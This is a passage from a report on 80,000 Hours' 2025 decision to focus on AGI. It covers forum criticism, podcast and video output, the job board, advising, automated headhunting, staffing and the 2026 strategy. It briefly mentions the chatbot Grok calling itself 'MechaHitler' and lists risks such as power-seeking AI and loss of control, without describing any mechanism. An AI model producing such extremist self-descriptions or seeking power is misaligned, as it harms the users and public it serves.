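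Staff accepted that the change might slow the growth of effective altruism. Chana Messinger, who had joined in February to run the video programme, expected the movement to gain fewer newcomers but thought the change was worth it. Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would contribute at least slightly less to the movement's growth, and she had already dropped a planned update to its article on building effective altruism. She hoped the new message would attract other people, such as older professionals. Bowerman said that the organisation's purpose was to help solve pressing problems, not to bring people into the movement. Nick Laing replied that it still played an enormous role in bringing people in.

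The change affected university groups more immediately. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said his group asked students finishing its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for career advice. The organisers were already uneasy about this because of the emphasis on AI, and he said they would now probably stop. Jess Binksmith, the chief of staff at 80,000 Hours, suggested giving students several advisers to choose from and explaining where 80,000 Hours might overlook something. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought students were better off knowing where the advice would lead than getting advice that only appeared open. That is a good reason for 80,000 Hours to be candid, but it did not solve Birnbaum's problem of where else to send students.

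Laing objected mainly to the announcement itself, which he called insensitive to people working on global health and animal welfare. He said that staff had left out the most serious costs, which made the decision look less carefully considered than it probably was. Manuel Allgaier disagreed and found the tone clear and sober. But Bowerman apologised for the hurt, and Koehler, who had reviewed the text for clarity, wished she had done more to show that staff understood the costs. Messinger conceded that the post "alone doesn't fully make the case".

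### Doubts about AGI timelines and a safe path

David Mathers admired the organisation for doing something socially awkward on principle, but he strongly objected to its use of the Metaculus forecast as evidence. Despite the question's title, an AI system could meet its conditions by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. It would not have to work on anything for days or weeks, or learn new tasks as fast as people do. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI, but said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. By Fenwick's account, the forecast had shifted from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030. Bowerman had explained the mismatch in a footnote to the internal strategy document, but staff cut it from the forum version for brevity.

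A commenter called JWS suggested that the podcast invite more well-informed sceptics, such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. JWS thought that people outside the AI safety community would otherwise suspect that staff had not tested their views against serious opposition.

Geoffrey Miller supported more emphasis on AI risk but objected to the goal of "helping the transition to AGI go well", which he thought assumed that AGI could be built safely. He saw no good argument that it could. If it could not, he argued, 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop its development. He also accused the organisation of doing a lot of harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies in the hope of improving them from within. In his view, the companies had used these recruits to look responsible while they raced ahead with AI development.

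Koehler answered that research on how to pause AI development would fit the new focus, and that a pause would probably help if everyone could be made to observe it. But she was more hopeful than Miller about reaching AGI safely, and less hopeful that the world would give up such a profitable technology. She did not respond to his criticism of sending people to work at AI companies. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours had warned that people working at AI companies can do a lot of accidental harm, and had urged anyone taking such a job to stay focused on doing good. This advice to individuals did not answer Miller's question of whether sending them there helped at all. His evidence was that the companies kept accelerating, but that does not show what they would have done without those employees.

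The commenter Maxtandy feared that people might keep control of advanced AI and use it to expand factory farming enormously. Fenwick sympathised, and said staff spoke of making AGI "go well" partly because they worried about harmful values becoming permanent as well as about extinction.

### If AI had levelled off

Harnes also asked what would happen if AI plateaued at abilities that were impressive but not transformative, which he thought could damage the organisation's credibility for years. Koehler accepted this risk, and said that slow progress would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours' impact but better for the world. Another commenter, SiebeRozendal, wondered why people gave less thought to the credit 80,000 Hours would earn if it proved right.

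AI progress had not plateaued by late 2026. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length was about an hour on its mostly software tasks in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced its new focus. Later models have managed much longer tasks.

This supports the organisation's expectation that AI would advance quickly, although success on software tasks does not show when AGI will arrive. This is much weaker evidence for the strategy. zdgroff already believed that AI was probably the top cause, and Lohmar's argument for a general adviser did not depend on slow progress. Fast progress makes a shortage of people working on AI safety more serious, but whether a narrower 80,000 Hours supplies more of them depends on whom it attracts, whom it loses and what jobs they take.

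## What changed in the organisation's work in 2025 and 2026

After the announcement, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism both received questions about how much 80,000 Hours' services would change. 80,000 Hours staff responded in *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term* (2025), which gave tentative plans for each programme. The podcast and website would change most, while advising and headhunting, which already leaned towards AI, would change less. By late 2026 80,000 Hours had carried out most of these plans and grown considerably, but had published little about how many more people were working on AI safety as a result.

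### The podcast

Staff expected about 80% of podcast episodes to focus on AI, up from roughly 40% of the main feed over the previous two years. For 2024 alone, Rodriguez counted 12 AI episodes out of 38, or about a third. The podcast appears to have reached the expected share. Judging by their titles, 16 of the 20 episodes that 80,000 Hours released between 31 March and 6 August 2026 were about AI. The other four were a compilation of old interviews on global health, a conversation about staying sane while trying to save the world, an episode on intergalactic war, and one with Todd on what makes a dream job.

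80,000 Hours changed the podcast's content before it changed the podcast's description. In February 2026 it was still advertising conversations about "the world's most pressing problems". By May it was promising "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

The team also wanted to produce more, and in mid-2025 it was considering three episodes a week. It released 20 episodes in spring and summer 2026, or about one a week, including narrated articles and short commentaries. That is not much more than in 2024, when the podcast released 45 interviews. Output may still rise, since the podcast went from two hosts to four during 2026. The new hosts were Qureshi and Tom Reed, who had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute.

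Some long-time listeners disliked the narrower range. One commented on 80,000 Hours' late-2025 post *changes to the 80k podcast* that they had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another, Matt, called it "a niche podcast for people who already think AI is very important" and could not imagine it drawing anyone new into the field. A member of the podcast team replied that they had independently started to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive. They promised to consider the complaints when planning 2026, but did not expect the show to interest EA Forum readers as much as it once had, because it now had a different purpose.

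These commenters were existing fans, so they can't tell us much about people who found the podcast later. The podcast was gaining a new audience on YouTube, which accounted for 64% of its listening and viewing time in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024. However, 80,000 Hours said in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than its other listeners.

### Films and articles

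80,000 Hours reached far more people with its films. It had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, before the change of focus, and on 9 July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Messinger ran the programme and Aric Floyd, a former actor, presented. The first film was a 34-minute account of *AI 2027*, a report imagining how AI systems that help to improve themselves might transform the world within a few years. The film had nearly two million views in its first week and 5.1 million by the time of the September 2025 review. In a recruitment post in May 2026, Koehler put the total at more than 10 million.

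The second film, released that October, was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It passed three million views and won a Webby, an award for work on the internet. When 80,000 Hours announced the third in early 2026, the video team wrote that the first two had touched on its main idea without addressing it directly. This one presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

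The video team wants to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. As of September 2025, it had not decided how to measure its success. View counts show that the films had a large audience, but they don't measure whether anyone changed jobs after watching.

Staff added a section on AI careers to the website, along with profiles of three problems: AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. In spring 2026 they added reviews of careers in AI safety advocacy, in building the AI safety field, and in research on the largest questions about humanity's future.

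They had also said they would stop writing new articles on topics unrelated to AI, and they mostly stopped. The closest things to exceptions in early 2026 were a review of careers in US electoral politics, which gave AI as one of its reasons for choosing that path, and some general tips for job applicants. Older articles on other topics remained easy to find. In November 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours website still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", below loss of control of AI and extreme concentration of power.

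### The job board and advising

The job board's staff planned to spend more time choosing AI jobs and to automate more of the selection of jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare. In those areas they would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, and they warned that coverage might suffer where no good evaluator existed. By September 2025 they were experimenting with labels for the most important AI jobs and had changed the page on recommended organisations to favour those with promising AI openings.

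The board seems to have shrunk since then. It published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. In spring 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* said staff posted "over three thousand new jobs each year". The later figure is loose and does not show which cause areas lost listings, but it fits the plan to be more selective.

Advisers would still talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to those not mainly interested in AI. They also began to approach talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety, instead of only waiting for applications. According to the September 2025 review, a stricter standard for applicants had reduced calls by about 20%. Demand already far exceeded the team's capacity, with 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls in 2024.

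The organisation now uses software to help some of the people its advisers cannot. In late 2025, the team launched a trial version of a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls and gives career advice. By November 2026 the website was offering anyone a free "AI career advisor".

### Automated headhunting

The headhunters already worked mainly on AI, so their methods changed more than their subject. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time. In late April 2025, the team launched an automated version, in which a hiring manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list of candidates, and a person checked the list before sending it. This took as little as five minutes of staff time. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with its previous quarterly record of 47.

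Staff were unsure whether the automated lists were as good as the ones people made. By the end of the year they had shifted their effort to searches in which a person did more of the work, with help from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on the last two quarters of 2025 explained that a few excellent searches for the best organisations were worth more than many good ones.

This change reduced the number of searches only briefly. De Santis (2026), in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. The AI system now drew an initial list from a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refined the list. Hiring managers contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as in a typical quarter. The database had become the main constraint, since roughly half the people organisations eventually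 hired for these roles had never been in it.

Between the restart in 2023 and September 2025, the team conducted 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which it thought its searches had some effect, about one for every 20 searches. De Santis wrote in August 2026 that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

Staff said 15 placements in 2025 met a stricter test because the hiring organisation was not otherwise considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. These placements are better evidence of impact than millions of views, because staff asked what would have happened without the search. But they don't show how much good each person did in the new job, or what that person would have done instead.

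### Staff, costs and results

80,000 Hours' most complete figures cover the years before it announced the AGI focus:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalents) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million |
| Engagement hours | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |

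Engagement hours are an estimate of the time people spend on the website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles, excluding most of the time that results from paid marketing. From 2022 to 2024, they rose by 30% while costs rose by 56%. A reader on the EA Forum calculated that the cost per engagement hour had risen from $14.90 to $18.00. This comparison is a little unfair to the organisation, because the costs include advising, headhunting and the job board, while the hours do not.

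By September 2025, engagement hours for the year were more than double the total for 2024, mostly because of video. This increase is weak evidence that the new focus was working, since 80,000 Hours had just learned from its marketing that such figures can mean little. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results generally met or exceeded its expectations until an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as staff wanted. Staff decided to cut marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. Newsletter growth then slowed and website visits fell, which staff attributed mainly to the cut.

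Placements are closer to what 80,000 Hours wants to achieve. In its September 2025 review, it knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024. It then surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates, though the board was also sending more weak applicants than in 2024. Staff think the true number of placements could be up to three times the number tracked. But the count includes volunteer projects and fellowships as well as jobs, and some of these people would have found the same opportunity elsewhere.

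The only figure for career changes is a running total. As of early 2026, 80,000 Hours said that more than 3,000 people had told it they had moved to higher-impact paths because of its advice. This total depends on users' own judgement and covers the organisation's whole history, so it cannot show whether the AGI focus increased the rate of career changes.

80,000 Hours warned that its 2025 review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", because staff kept it short and found challenges harder to write about clearly. They had considered not publishing a review, since they were not raising money at the time. They have since switched to brief half-yearly updates. As of early September 2026, the latest update on the organisation's *Organisational reviews* page covered the end of 2025.

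### Growth under Bowerman

80,000 Hours reached 50 primary staff in early 2026. This count is narrower than the full-time equivalents in the table, which include contractors. The two largest teams were operations, with 15 people, and career services (advising, headhunting and the job board), with 12. In May, Koehler wrote that the organisation was trying to grow significantly that year and that a staff shortage was one of its biggest constraints.

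A reader called Tristan asked why 80,000 Hours had only 50 staff after 15 years. A staff member replied that not growing earlier was probably a mistake. They blamed overcautious hiring and "several CEO transitions in a few years", which had left the strategy and leadership uncertain. This supports the claim in the September 2025 review that the interim period had made it harder to plan ambitiously.

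By November 2026, the 80,000 Hours team page listed 61 primary staff. Bowerman was still CEO, Todd was president and Mayer was director of special projects. Hutchinson, who had moved from advising to the podcast in 2025, was director of studio and strategy, and Huon Porteous ran career services. Koehler and Fenwick, who had answered much of the criticism of the AGI decision, were no longer listed.

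### The 2026 strategy and Todd's book

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) published a fuller statement of its strategy. The organisation said it was focusing on dangers from advanced AI that could threaten humanity's survival or future, such as power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks that AI makes worse. Its staff thought these were the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

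The statement has a longer timeline than the 2025 announcement. Staff wrote that AI would probably be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and possibly much sooner. They explained that they had chosen a conservative date to keep the document from becoming outdated, and that readers should not take it as their current forecast. They also said that their priorities would change if they no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. They did not name a level of AI progress or investment that would prompt this change, although untanglerfish had asked them for one a year earlier.

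The statement listed four cultural values: ambitious long-term impact, a modest and scientific mindset, openness and honesty, and a "fast, innovative, AI-focused internal culture". The organisation published a separate page on its values that autumn. It still considered itself part of the effective altruism ecosystem, but aimed to act on its own views and reach a much wider audience. That audience was mainly English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45, and staff also counted the language models these people consult as part of it.

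Penguin published Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* the same month. It is a revised edition of the career guide with two new chapters on AI. One explains how AI is affecting the job market, and the other argues that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. In a podcast interview about the book, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needed to bet on the shortest timeline. A recent graduate and a senior official, for example, would have their greatest influence at different times.

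The book still begins with the broad question of how to have a good career, and Todd promoted it to people with no particular interest in AI. According to the Hoover Institution, he discussed whether high pay makes people happier and how much good doctors do on the economics podcast *EconTalk*. The book and the online career guide still give newcomers a general introduction, which partly answers the worry that they would find only advice about AI.

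People who already want to work on another problem have less to gain from 80,000 Hours than before. Its advisers said they would refer promising applicants elsewhere when they lacked the expertise to help. An important consideration in judging the decision is how well Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and other advisers have served these people since 2025. 80,000 Hours' own figures do not show this, because they do not track the people it turns away or those who never apply.

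### Appeals to the public

By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was also asking for help from people who had no plans to change careers. On 25 November, its Substack newsletter published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), which suggested seven projects for the general public. Wiblin urged readers to tell friends and family about their concerns, speak out on social media and contact their elected representatives.

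Wiblin argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but did not yet treat it as one of the most important political issues. If Americans did, he thought, their government could easily stop the race to superintelligence, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need enormously expensive machines at known locations. He hoped for a treaty with China to develop superintelligence slowly and carefully. If China refused, he thought the United States could use persuasion, concessions, threats or, as a last resort, sabotage.

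This is more political campaigning than career advice, and it brings Wiblin closer to Geoffrey Miller, who said in 2025 that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI if nobody could build it safely. Unlike Miller, Wiblin was asking for careful development and still thought working on the problem full-time was the best option for those who could. He added that readers who spoke up might lead someone else to take such a job.
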